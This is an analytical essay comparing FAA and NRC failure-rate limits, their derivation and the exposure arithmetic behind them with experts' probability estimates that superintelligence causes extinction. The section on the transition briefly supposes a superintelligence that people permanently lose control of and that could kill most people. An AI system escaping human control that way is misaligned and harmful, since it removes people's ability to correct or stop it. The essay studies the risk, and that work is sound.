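# Engineering failure rates and the one-time risk of a transition to superintelligence

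## The comparison and the terms needed to test it

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power express the risk they will tolerate as a very low rate of failure per flight hour or per year of reactor operation. For the worst class of aircraft failure, the US figure is one in a billion per flight hour. Some writers on artificial intelligence now compare such rates with the chance that building superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) ends in an irreversible catastrophe. Airliners fly millions of hours a year, whereas superintelligence would presumably arrive once, so the relevance of these rates is less obvious than the comparison suggests.

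### Russell's argument

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, made the comparison to the journalist Damian Whitworth in December 2025, in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*. He argued that if people accept a one in ten million chance of a nuclear meltdown per year, they should accept at most a one in 100 million chance of extinction, and perhaps only one in a billion. He concluded that today's AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

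Russell's limit on the risk of extinction is thus ten to a hundred times stricter than his limit for a meltdown. He did not explain this factor, which looks small given that a meltdown leaves nearly everyone alive. But his meltdown limit is much stricter than the one in ten thousand per reactor-year that regulators use for damage to a reactor's core.

Russell gave the meltdown figure per year but stated no period for the extinction figure. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes pre-trial testimony from that same month, in Elon Musk's case against Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in which Russell did give one. He put the risk that humanity would accept as reasonable at "closer to 1 in 100 million per year". He also said that the risk from AI should be no worse than the background risk from asteroids and the like. A month later he told the German newspaper Handelsblatt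 (2026) that the acceptable level for extinction would presumably be zero. Any positive probability fails that standard, whereas somebody could in principle meet a target of one in 100 million per year. Russell has since asked governments to "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence", as he put it to NDTV.

The other half of Russell's comparison is the danger that AI actually poses. Whitworth reports estimates of 10% to 25% from the heads of AI companies. Dividing these by one in 100 million gives at least ten million, well above Russell's own multiple, which suggests that the estimates and the one in 100 million figure may not be in the same unit.

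### The same figures in papers on AI risk

Researchers had drawn comparisons with these industries before Russell's interview. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI asked how AI companies should decide what is too dangerous to build or release. Companies mostly use capability thresholds, which require extra safeguards once a model can do certain things. The researchers proposed adding risk thresholds, which are limits that a company or regulator sets in advance on the likelihood and severity of harm.

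They took their precedents from aviation and nuclear power. US aviation guidance limits failures that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing" to one in a billion per flight hour. The UK nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in ten thousand per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. Both are rates, but they concern different events, and neither is the rate of the meltdown Russell refers to.

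Yet the same paper attributes much of the danger from AI to "a small number of high-stakes development and deployment decisions", such as whether to start a large training run or release a model. Koessler and her co-authors illustrate the risk a company might accept with a release that causes a 0.01% increase in the risk of a malicious actor acquiring a biological weapon. That figure applies to a single decision, unlike the precedents, which are measured per flight hour. However, they considered estimates of AI risk so unreliable that a risk threshold should inform a decision without determining it, mainly by helping companies choose their capability thresholds.

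People still borrow from other fields of engineering, though they often borrow methods rather than numbers. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point to two recent proposals that adapt established practice from nuclear power and aviation, one for identifying and analysing AI risks and one for managing them. They also list choosing criteria for acceptable risk as one of the steps where advanced AI raises unsolved problems.

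In September 2026, the Axios article *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. This is closer to the AI case than anything in the aviation rules, because it gives a single probability for a whole generation of aircraft rather than a rate per flight hour.

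### What the current estimates are estimates of

That article was prompted by the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who left in September 2026 and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (roughly, how to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend), publicly agreed that the danger was real and estimated its probability. Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* quotes his post at length. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given his own estimate a year earlier, which Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reported. People in the field call such an estimate a p(doom), short for probability of doom.

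| Who | Estimate | Event | Period | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | more than 10% | AI kills all humans | the next decade | Fox LA |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none given | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | 10–20% | AI causes human extinction | none given | Axios |
| Elon Musk, xAI | up to 20% | "doom", not further specified | none given | Axios |
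| Sundar Pichai, Google | 10% | catastrophic harm to humanity | none given | Whitworth |
| Emmett Shear, briefly head of OpenAI | 5–50% | human extinction | none given | Handelsblatt |

Hubinger's is the only estimate with both an exact event and a period, which is ten years. He thinks the risk from present models is low and worries instead about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. His estimate is therefore for one thing that may happen at some point in the ten years, rather than for a steady danger throughout them.

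Even a clearly stated time period can be misreported. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly but a few lines later restates it as "by 2030", which shortens ten years to about four. Coxon had written "by the end of the decade", which is easy to confuse with Hubinger's phrase, but converting the estimate to a yearly rate gives a very different answer for each period.

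Accounts of Amodei's 25% estimate differ on which event it covers. The Axios report describes the question as the probability that AI destroys humanity. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* reproduces Axios's post from the day, in which the question is whether AI "ends in disaster", and interprets his answer to include threats to societal systems and badly misused AI. Whitworth describes the event as "catastrophic harm to humanity". Amodei himself gave the remaining 75% to things going "really, really well". The two figures add up to 100, which leaves no room for a middling outcome, so it is hard to read the 25% as a considered estimate of extinction in particular.

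Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, reasonably complains about this looseness. The phrase in the title comes from Samuel Marks, and Benthall asks which outcomes are supposed to be similarly bad to extinction. Russell told Handelsblatt that safety is fairly simple to define for an aeroplane, which should not touch the ground unless somebody wants it to, while a general-purpose AI system can do harm in countless ways.

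Some estimates are conditional, but people repeat them without the condition. In the Handelsblatt interview, Russell said that AI companies themselves put the chance of extinction at 10%, 20%, 25% or even 50% *if* they reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that at least equals humans in every respect. He gave only a 25% chance that the necessary breakthroughs would come before the investment bubble bursts. Multiplying the two gives a 2.5% to 12.5% chance that AGI arrives before the bubble bursts and then causes extinction. This is only an illustration, because it combines Russell's forecast with the companies' estimates, but quoting the 50% without its condition would overstate that combined risk by a factor of four.

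The range of opinion is wider than the table shows. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers notes that a 30% chance of AI killing everyone within five years is not an extreme position "in some circles". He does not endorse the figure and says he is very uncertain. He specifies that by risk he means extinction by AI and nothing milder.

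All of these numbers are credences, meaning probabilities that express how confident someone should be, rather than observed frequencies. Russell testified that he could not say where the economist Daron Acemoglu's 25% estimate came from, beyond its being Acemoglu's best guess. Axios writes that at AI laboratories, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Shendruk argues that readers should stop trusting such figures because no data support them. She is right that the data are missing, so nobody can check the probability against a record of past cases, but this does not show that the probability is small.

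### Rates, exposure and single attempts

Comparing a credence about one event with an engineering rate requires four terms.

*Exposure* is the amount of operation over which people run a risk. Different industries measure it in hours, flights, reactor-years or attempts. Ten reactors running for three years add up to 30 reactor-years.

A *failure rate* is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure. The usual symbol is the Greek letter λ.

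*Cumulative probability* is the chance of at least one failure over a stated total exposure. Calculating it from a failure rate also requires knowing the total exposure.

*Probability per event* is the chance of failure in one attempt, and it has no unit of time. In Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers, the chance is one in six per pull of the trigger, however long the player hesitates. *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Russell accused governments of letting private companies play Russian roulette with every human being on earth.

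A short formula links a failure rate λ to the cumulative probability P over an exposure T:

P = 1 − exp(−λT)

We can derive this formula by dividing the exposure into n equal slices. If n is large, the chance of failure in any one slice is about λT/n, so the chance of getting through all of them is about (1 − λT/n)ⁿ. As n grows, that product approaches exp(−λT), which gives P = 1 − exp(−λT). This holds only if the failure rate is the same in every slice and a period without failure doesn't change the chance of failure afterward.

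A country with 100 reactors that each run for 40 years has an exposure of 4,000 reactor-years. If each reactor has a core damage frequency of one in ten thousand per reactor-year, λT is 0.4, so the country should expect 0.4 accidents. The chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−0.4), or about 33%. For a single reactor over its 40 years, λT is 0.004 and the cumulative probability is 0.4%. When λT is small, it is practically equal to the cumulative probability, and most people just multiply the rate by the exposure.

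The same reasoning appears in arguments about extinction. A commenter on *AI might kill everyone*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that a typical mammal species lasts about a million years. That makes λ one in a million per year and the chance of extinction over ten years one in 100,000. Since humans are hardier than most mammals and live all over the globe, the commenter lowers this to about one in ten million, from all causes together, but says that a much higher figure is possible. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes a constant rate. None of those mammals was building something more intelligent than itself, so if humans attempt this in the next ten years, the mammal record comes from different conditions. Hubinger's estimate also departs from a constant rate, with low risk now and most of the danger concentrated around one development.

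Separate attempts need a different formula, one without λ or T. If each attempt fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When N is one, this equals p.

### The transition, and losses that nobody can reverse

The *transition* is the development and release of AI far more capable than humans, up to the point where nobody can undo it. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) calls a similar event a "rite of passage" that is turbulent and inevitable.

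Extinction is the clearest irreversible outcome, but permanently losing control of a superintelligence would also be irreversible, even if some people survived. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, expects that people who build superintelligence without more robust alignment will "permanently lose control of it". Axios quotes him as writing that most people could then die.

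The feared outcome of the transition would leave nobody able to stop the superintelligence, repair it or try again. An air crash is also irreversible for those on board, but investigators can still look for the cause, the manufacturer can fix the design, a regulator can ground the fleet, and other passengers can take the train. This difference is separate from severity, since a war or a pandemic can kill millions and leave the survivors able to recover.

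Russell also told Whitworth that living with AI more powerful than ourselves would be like the whole world boarding a plane that takes off, never lands, and "has to work perfectly for ever, having never been tried or tested before". This comparison involves two risks. The untested takeoff is a single attempt, so its risk is a probability per event. The endless flight is unlimited exposure, so any constant failure rate above zero brings the cumulative probability of failure as close to one as you like if T is long enough. An aviation rate per flight hour describes the risk during the flight, but the transition, as defined above, is mostly takeoff.

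If anything carries over from a failure rate to a single event, it might be the number itself, once somebody has found a defensible exposure to multiply it by. Or it might be only the engineers' habit of deciding how much risk is tolerable before building, then requiring the builder to show that the design meets that limit.

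## What the aviation and reactor figures measure

The aviation figure, one in a billion per flight hour, is a limit on the probability of one type of failure in an aircraft's systems. It is not the probability of a crash, because an airliner can fail in many ways and many crashes have nothing to do with its systems. The American reactor figure, one in ten thousand per reactor-year, is for damage to the core, and a core can melt without killing anyone outside the plant. We therefore need to know which event each figure is for and how regulators arrived at it before comparing it with the risk of a transition to superintelligence.

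### Where one in a billion comes from

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft in the United States. An appendix to *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the FAA's guidance for manufacturers of large airliners, gives a short history of the number.

The history starts in the 1960s, when the British officials certifying Concorde took the rate of severe accidents from all causes to be about one per million flight hours. They roughly estimated that a tenth of those accidents came from the design of the aircraft's systems, such as flight controls, hydraulics and electrics. They concluded that Concorde's systems should cause less than one severe accident per ten million flight hours.

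This limit applied to all catastrophic system failures added together. Checking it meant analysing every hazard and summing the results, a task that the FAA calls "onerous and somewhat impractical". When the British wrote their general requirements for airliners, they took a shortcut. They assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share of the total. (A failure condition is one defined way in which system failures affect the aircraft and the people in it, such as the loss of all hydraulic power.) In full:

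10⁻⁶ (severe accidents per flight hour) × 1/10 (share due to systems) × 1/100 (share per failure condition) = 10⁻⁹

The British assumed for convenience that an aircraft has 100 potential catastrophic failure conditions, though nobody had counted them. An aircraft with 300, all exactly at the limit, would have three times the total risk the British meant to allow. The FAA adopted the British approach in 1982 and has kept the limit for each condition ever since.

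British regulators based this arithmetic on how often aircraft already crashed, not on how much risk passengers would accept. They asked that a new aircraft's systems do no worse. This method is hard to apply to superintelligence, because there are no earlier transitions from which to calculate a rate.

### What the limit covers

The FAA sorts failure conditions by severity and requires each class to be about a hundred times rarer than the next less severe class. The one-in-a-billion figure is the limit for the most severe class.

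| Class | Effect | Upper limit per flight hour | What the limit means in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | 10⁻³ | may happen to each aircraft during its life |
| Major | significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ | unlikely for any one aircraft, but may happen several times among many of the same type |
| Hazardous | much smaller margins, a few people seriously hurt or killed | 10⁻⁷ | may happen a few times in the life of all aircraft of the type |
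| Catastrophic | two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | should never happen in the life of all aircraft of the type |

The table sets the same limit for a failure that kills two people as for one that kills four hundred, so it gives no direct guidance on larger losses. If it were extended, with each new category's limit a hundred times stricter than the last, Russell's step from a meltdown to human extinction would span one category at most.

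The law requires catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable", which the last column of the table explains in terms of the whole life of a fleet rather than an hour of flight. The number is a guideline for manufacturers who use calculations to show that they meet this requirement. The FAA treats a calculated one in a billion as some evidence but not necessarily enough. If experience shows that the failure can happen, the calculation does not make the design acceptable. Because data on component failures are imprecise, the FAA may also accept a result up to three times the limit.

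The figures apply only to hazards the FAA calls "statistically controllable", which in practice means those engineers can estimate from failure data. The agency does not think it feasible to put numbers on pilots' mistakes, and other rules cover airframe strength and engines that burst. Evacuations vary so much that the agency could not work out which scenarios manufacturers should have to analyse for evacuation slides and emergency lighting, so it required particular design features or reliability tests instead of using probabilities. The rules for this equipment may be a better aviation precedent than the one-in-a-billion figure for regulating a danger that nobody can quantify.

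The limit leaves out so much that it cannot be a target for how often aircraft crash. The FAA says that its values "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations".

For failures that matter only during one phase of a flight, such as takeoff, the FAA applies its limit per flight, however long the flight is. This prevents a manufacturer from making the risk look smaller by averaging it over a ten-hour flight. The probability of a catastrophic failure at takeoff must therefore be no more than about one in a billion per takeoff. Assessing a transition to superintelligence requires the same kind of figure, a probability per event. But the FAA's limit applies to one takeoff among the millions that a fleet makes, and to one failure condition among perhaps a hundred.

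### No single failure may be catastrophic

A rule older than the numerical limit requires aircraft designers to assume that any single part or connection will fail during any flight, "regardless of its probability", and to show that the result would not be catastrophic. The FAA would therefore normally reject a design in which the failure of one valve would bring down the aircraft, even if the valve failed only once in a trillion flight hours, a thousand times less often than the numerical limit allows.

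This rule is also why the Concorde standard set no number for an individual catastrophic failure condition. The standard was meant to prevent any single failure from causing one, whatever the failure's probability. The British later introduced the one-in-a-billion figure but did not apply it to single failures with a catastrophic outcome.

The agency may make narrow exceptions for single failures that become catastrophic only in weather or operating conditions that are themselves extremely remote, and for those so physically implausible that it never expects them to occur. The airframe is partly a separate matter because an aircraft cannot carry a backup wing.

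In general, the one-in-a-billion figure applies to combinations of failures, after the designer has dealt with every part whose failure alone would be fatal. The FAA lists eleven design techniques for preventing such combinations, including backups, physical separation, warnings to the crew, and margins for unforeseen conditions. It says that one technique alone is rarely enough.

Writers who compare AI with aviation usually quote the number and omit this rule. But the rule is easier to apply to a single event, since it requires no failure rate or exposure. If a safe transition depended on one alignment method working the first time, with no backup, an aviation regulator would presumably reject the plan regardless of how likely the method was to fail.

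### How engineers calculate such small numbers

Engineers calculate a failure probability of one in a billion by multiplying larger probabilities, which they can estimate from experience with parts, rather than by testing an aircraft for a billion hours before certifying it.

The FAA includes a worked example with several pairs of failures. In one pair, a working part fails once in 100,000 hours. Its backup fails once in a million hours, but the backup's failure is latent, meaning that nobody notices it until the next check, and the checks come every ten hours. On a flight of two and a half hours, the calculation is:

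- chance that the working part fails during the flight: 10⁻⁵ × 2.5 = 2.5 × 10⁻⁵
- chance that the backup has already failed: 10⁻⁶ × 10 = 10⁻⁵
- chance of both: 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight, or 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour

The pair is comfortably inside the limit, although neither part comes close to meeting it alone. The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. If one fire can destroy both parts, or if both contain the same design error, the true probability could be thousands of times higher. The FAA therefore asks for separate studies of anything that could make both parts fail together, from burst tyres to mistakes in the specification.

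Another pair in the same example has a one in a billion chance of both parts failing for the flight. That is within the hourly limit, but the pair still doesn't meet the FAA's standard. Its working part is very reliable, but its backup goes a thousand hours between checks and has a four in a thousand chance of having already failed. The FAA wants that chance to be no more than one in a thousand, so that an aircraft does not spend long periods one failure away from disaster.

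The FAA introduced this requirement in *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the rule that the guidance explains. The agency had found that accidents and incidents were happening partly because its standards did too little about latent failures. It had used the one-in-a-billion figure for four decades by then, but its rules still did not prevent it from certifying an aircraft in which a latent failure and one more failure could together cause a catastrophe.

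### The American safety goals for reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) started instead from the risks that people already run. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* traces its safety goals to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which damaged a reactor's core. A presidential commission then recommended that the NRC spell out its safety objectives. The NRC published its final goals in 1986, after years of workshops and drafts and a two-year trial.

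The main goal is that people should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health" from a nuclear plant. The NRC measures this with two objectives:

- For an average person living within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
- For people living within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other causes of cancer.

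*Insights on Risk Margins at Nuclear Power Plants* (2018), from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the power industry, converts these percentages into annual risks. Americans have about a five in ten thousand chance per year of dying in an accident, so the plant may add up to five in ten million. Their chance of dying of cancer is about two in a thousand per year, so the plant may add up to two in a million.

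The same method would set a very strict limit on extinction risk. The NRC allows a plant to add a thousandth of the background risk, whereas Russell would let the risk from AI equal the background risk of extinction, about one in 100 million per year. A thousandth of that would be one in 100 billion per year.

But the NRC's goals leave out sabotage and the theft of nuclear material. *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2001), a revision proposed by the NRC's top manager, keeps this exclusion and the reason for it, that there was no basis for measuring those risks. The exclusion is a serious gap for anyone applying the goals to AI, because many of the feared outcomes involve deliberate action, either by people who misuse an AI system or by the system itself.

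### Why one in ten thousand for core damage

People usually quote a limit for reactors of one large-scale melting of fuel in 10,000 reactor-years, but the NRC's 1986 goals don't include it. An advisory committee proposed that limit in 1980, and the NRC put a similar figure in its 1983 trial version, then removed it from the final one. In 1990, according to the NRC, the commissioners called one in 10,000 "a very useful subsidiary benchmark" for judging rules on accident prevention, and it has been a subsidiary goal ever since. A second subsidiary goal is one in 100,000 per year for a large early release, in which a lot of radioactive material escapes before people nearby have had time to leave.

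The reasons for choosing one in ten thousand were partly practical. The 1980 committee thought that earthquakes, sabotage and other events that could disable several systems at once would make it hard to show with great confidence that a reactor did much better than that. It therefore also wanted a limit on large releases once the fuel had melted. The Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry group, backed the same number in 1981 because it wanted accidents as bad as Three Mile Island to happen no more than about once in several decades across the expected fleet, partly to limit stress for people living nearby and financial losses for the owners. Neither argument implies that a one in ten thousand chance of killing a great many people would be tolerable.

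The core damage figure is tolerable because other barriers, such as the containment building and evacuation, help protect the public if the core is damaged. Some people associated with the NRC wanted to make core damage a fundamental goal. In *Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, Travers (2000) advised against including the figure in that goal because, for most plants, it could be stricter than the goals on deaths.

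All these figures are goals, not limits. The policy also includes the sentence "The Commission is discussing acceptable risks, not acceptable deaths", which Travers kept in the proposed revision. The commissioners do not appear to have adopted that revision, since the NRC's list *Commission Policy Statements*, updated in August 2026, still has only the 1986 version.

The NRC has been reluctant to make such numbers binding. White (2024), in *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, recounts that the NRC's staff drafted a rule for new kinds of reactor that would have required applicants to meet the two objectives on deaths. The commissioners voted this down, and one of them proposed that applicants choose and justify a measure of risk themselves. The NRC released draft guidance on how to do so, *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial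 Nuclear Plants* (2026), for public comment in August 2026. Describing one in ten thousand as the risk of a meltdown that American law permits would therefore be an overstatement.

### How analysts estimate core damage

These estimates come from probabilistic risk assessment, which the NRC first applied to a whole reactor in a 1975 study. Analysts list the events that could start an accident, estimate how often each occurs, and work out which safety systems and operators would have to fail for the core to overheat.

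In an invented example, a plant loses its outside power once in 20 years. When that happens, all its emergency generators fail one time in a thousand, and when they do, the operators fail to restore power in time one time in ten. The sequence has a frequency of 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.1, or five in a million per reactor-year. Analysts repeat this for every sequence they can think of and add up the results to get the core damage frequency.

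That is a Level 1 assessment. Level 2 extends the analysis to the release of radioactive material, and Level 3 to deaths among the public. Each level adds uncertainty, which is the main reason the NRC uses core damage and large early release as stand-ins for the goals for limiting deaths.

EPRI describes how the NRC used results for the Surry plant in Virginia to check that the stand-ins were strict enough. Suppose a plant has a large early release once in 100,000 years, exactly at the goal. In the more severe releases at Surry, a person living nearby would have about a 3% chance of prompt death. Multiplying the two gives a risk of three in ten million per year, below the five in ten million that the NRC allows. Similarly, core damage once in 10,000 years, multiplied by a 0.4% chance of fatal cancer, gives four in ten million per year, a fifth of what the NRC allows for cancer deaths.

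Later NRC studies found that cores would melt more slowly than analysts had assumed, leaving more time to evacuate, and that less radioactive material would escape. Using one of these newer results, EPRI calculates that a plant that just met the goal for large early releases would have a risk of prompt deaths more than 20,000 times lower than the objective allows. EPRI works for an industry that would benefit from looser regulation, but the NRC did most of the underlying analysis. The margin depends heavily on evacuation, which has no obvious equivalent in a global loss of control over AI.

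Travers lists three kinds of uncertainty in such assessments. The failure rates may be wrong, the model may be wrong, and the analysts may have left something out. A wrong failure rate is the easiest to deal with, because analysts can try a range of values, but the calculation omits any accident that nobody thought of.

### What has actually happened

Aircraft crash far less often now than when the British made their calculation. In most recent years, ten or fewer of the world's roughly 40 million airline flights have ended in a fatal accident. Flights average a little over two hours, so even ten fatal accidents would be about one per ten million flight hours. That is about a tenth of the rate the British assumed for the 1960s, thanks in part to decades of accident investigation, but still about a hundred times higher than one in a billion.

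The record covers accidents from all causes, while the limit applies to a single failure condition, so an accident rate above the limit does not mean that manufacturers are missing it. A hundred failure conditions, each exactly at the limit, would together cause one catastrophe per ten million hours, which is about the rate at which airlines now have accidents from all causes. Since system failures cause only some of those accidents, either airliners have fewer than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions or most of those conditions are well inside the limit.

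The FAA has kept the Concorde numbers because the safety achieved in service remains acceptable. It attributes that safety to fail-safe design combined with numerical and non-numerical guidance. The service record is good evidence that this combination works, but it cannot show how much the one-in-a-billion figure contributed.

The nuclear record is much smaller. Commercial reactors worldwide have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and three accidents have severely damaged the cores of five large reactors: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. That is about one accident per 7,000 reactor-years, or one damaged core per 4,000. Counts that include small early reactors are higher.

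Both rates are worse than the goal of one in ten thousand, but the difference is only weak evidence that reactors missed it. A fleet that exactly met the goal would average two accidents in 20,000 reactor-years. If accidents were independent, that fleet would still have three or more about a third of the time, and five or more about 5% of the time. A count of five therefore looks like stronger evidence, but it treats the three cores at Fukushima as independent when the same tsunami led to the loss of all three. The goal is also American, and the designers of Chernobyl had never agreed to it.

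Calculated frequencies for American plants are mostly below the goal. In 1988 the NRC began a programme that had every US plant examine itself. EPRI reports that fewer than 10% of pressurised-water reactors (the most common type) came out above one in ten thousand, and all the boiling-water reactors came out below it. The calculated values have since fallen further. But the trend EPRI plots covers only accidents that begin inside the plant and omits earthquakes, so it would not have included an accident like Fukushima, which accounts for three of the five damaged cores in the world's record.

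### Russell's one in ten million

Russell told Whitworth that an acceptable chance of a meltdown is one in ten million per year. None of the American reactor goals equals that figure.

| Event | Goal | Multiple of Russell's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Core damage | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | 1,000 |
| Large early release | 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year | 100 |
| Large release of any kind | 1 in 1,000,000 per reactor-year | 10 |
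| Fatal cancer, for a person within ten miles | 2 in 1,000,000 per year | 20 |
| Prompt death, for a person within a mile | 5 in 10,000,000 per year | 5 |

The goal of one in a million for a large release comes from the 1986 policy, which offered it as a guideline for the staff to study. The NRC never defined "large" and stopped trying in 1993, after its staff found that any definition would make the guideline far stricter than the goals on deaths. The same figure appears in earlier proposals, including one from 1976 in which the NRC's advisers suggested it for an accident about as bad as the crash of a mid-sized airliner.

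Russell may have meant one in a million, at least on another occasion. Koch's *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* gives Russell's example as a one in a million annual risk of a meltdown, ten times the risk given in Whitworth's interview. But the earlier one in a million figure was for a large release, which most meltdowns should not cause.

Among the American proposals, the closest match to one in ten million is a design target that Chauncey Starr of EPRI proposed in 1981 for the yearly risk of death that a plant imposes on one person. The NRC prints the target in a single sentence as both one in 100 million and 0.1 deaths per million people, which is one in ten million. One of these figures must be a mistake, and neither is the probability of a meltdown. In aviation, the British allowance for all of Concorde's catastrophic system failures together was exactly one in ten million,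 but that was per flight hour.

Russell's figure more likely comes from reactor designers, who have calculated core damage frequencies for recent designs of roughly one in a million to one in 100 million per reactor-year, a range that includes his. These are engineers' estimates of how well a design will perform, not of how much risk society would accept. Society accepts more risk than this, since it lets older reactors run. The operating record could not confirm such a low rate either. With about 400 reactors in the world, one in ten million per reactor-year would mean one meltdown in 25,000 years.

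Russell's multiple of 100,000 to a million depends heavily on this starting point. If he had started from the core damage goal, the same steps would have shown AI to be 100 to 1,000 times too dangerous. The guideline for a large release would have given a multiple of 10,000 to 100,000. That guideline seems a fairer comparison for a catastrophe, because core damage is mainly a loss to the plant's owner until radioactive material escapes. If the company heads' estimates are roughly right, AI fails the test from any of these starting points.

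## Converting a rate into a probability for one event

The formula P = 1 − exp(−λT) converts a failure rate λ into a probability, given an exposure T. Regulators publish λ for aircraft systems and reactors, but there is no agreed T for a transition to superintelligence, and the result depends mostly on which T we choose.

### Choosing an exposure

| Failure rate | Exposure | λT | Chance of at least one failure |
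|---|---|---|---|
| One catastrophic failure condition: 10⁻⁹ per flight hour | one hour | 10⁻⁹ | one in a billion |
| One catastrophic failure condition: 10⁻⁹ per flight hour | life of a fleet, 5 × 10⁷ hours | 0.05 | about 5% |
| A hundred such conditions: 10⁻⁷ per flight hour | one five-hour flight | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | one in two million |
| A hundred such conditions: 10⁻⁷ per flight hour | life of a fleet, 5 × 10⁷ hours | 5 | over 99% |
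| Core damage: 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year | one reactor for 60 years | 0.006 | 0.6% |
| Core damage: 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year | 400 reactors for 60 years | 2.4 | about 91% |

The fleet in the table is an illustrative one of a thousand aircraft that each fly 50,000 hours. All the equipment exactly meets the aviation limit or the reactor goal, yet the chance of failure ranges from one in a billion to near certainty. Someone who would accept a 5% risk from superintelligence can therefore cite the same aviation figure as someone who would accept only one in a billion.

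An hour of flight is a poor match for the transition because it is only a unit of measurement. A whole flight is better, since people board once and either arrive or don't. There is also a case for using the life of the fleet. People who worry about superintelligence mostly ask whether the catastrophe will ever happen, and the FAA asks the same about a catastrophic failure condition, which it does not expect to occur in the life of all aircraft of a type. A manufacturer can meet the numerical limit and still have a 5% chance of such a failure over the life of the fleet.

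Aviation standards can be strict about the risk on each flight and fairly lax about the risk across a fleet because no passenger is on every flight. Someone who spends 1,000 hours of their life in the air has a one in 10,000 chance of dying from the hundred failure conditions in the table, even though the fleet will almost certainly lose an aircraft to one of them. A transition to superintelligence would expose everyone to the same event. If the feared outcome is extinction, each person's risk is the same as the risk that it ever happens, so anyone borrowing the aviation figure has to choose between the low risk accepted for each passenger and the much higher risk accepted for the fleet.

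Another approach is to multiply the hourly failure rate by the length of the transition. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of how to pace AI development, uses an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, of 18 months from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Eighteen months is about 13,000 hours, so a hundred failure conditions, each at the aviation limit, would give a total risk of about 0.13%. This method would allow a developer who took three years twice as much risk. A slower transition may well be safer, but that doesn't justify permitting it more risk.

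Multiplying an aviation rate by any exposure is also a problem because the rate excludes early failures. The FAA tells manufacturers to use "mature constant failure rates after infant mortality and prior to wear out". Engineers use "infant mortality" for the cluster of failures that new equipment tends to have before the rate settles down. AI far more capable than humans would be entirely new at the transition, so the aviation rates describe a stage it would not yet have reached.

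### Aviation's rule for hazards tied to an event

Engineers face a similar problem with aircraft takeoffs. An aircraft takes off once per flight, so a danger that exists only at takeoff does not grow with the length of the flight.

MathPages' *Normalized Average Probability*, an article on the mathematics of aircraft certification, explains the usual method and where it comes from. The original aim was that any one system failure should have less than a 1% chance of causing a catastrophic accident in ten million flight hours. If the average flight lasts T hours, ten million hours contain 10⁷/T flights. If the failure has a probability P on each flight, the requirement is:

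(10⁷/T) × P < 10⁻², which is the same as P/T < 10⁻⁹

Engineers therefore calculate the probability per flight and divide it by the length of the average flight in hours.

MathPages then considers a system that is dangerous only in the first half hour of a flight, when its failure rate is 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, so the probability of failure in that period is 10⁻⁸ per flight. The last row below shows the result under the rule in Appendix F of the FAA's guidance.

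| | Aircraft with 10-hour flights | Aircraft with 2-hour flights |
|---|---|---|
| Probability per flight | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁸ |
| Takeoffs in ten million hours | 1 million | 5 million |
| Chance of catastrophe in ten million hours | 1% | 5% |
| Result if averaged over the flight | 10⁻⁹ per hour, just at the limit | 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, five times the limit |
| Result under the FAA's rule for a single phase | 10⁻⁸ per hour, ten times the limit | 10⁻⁸ per hour, ten times the limit |

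MathPages takes the averaging method from draft guidance that Europe's aviation regulator adopted. The FAA also uses it for most failures, except those confined to one phase of flight. For those failures, the manufacturer divides the probability per flight by one hour to compare it with the hourly limits, which changes the unit but not the number. The system in the example would fail on both aircraft.

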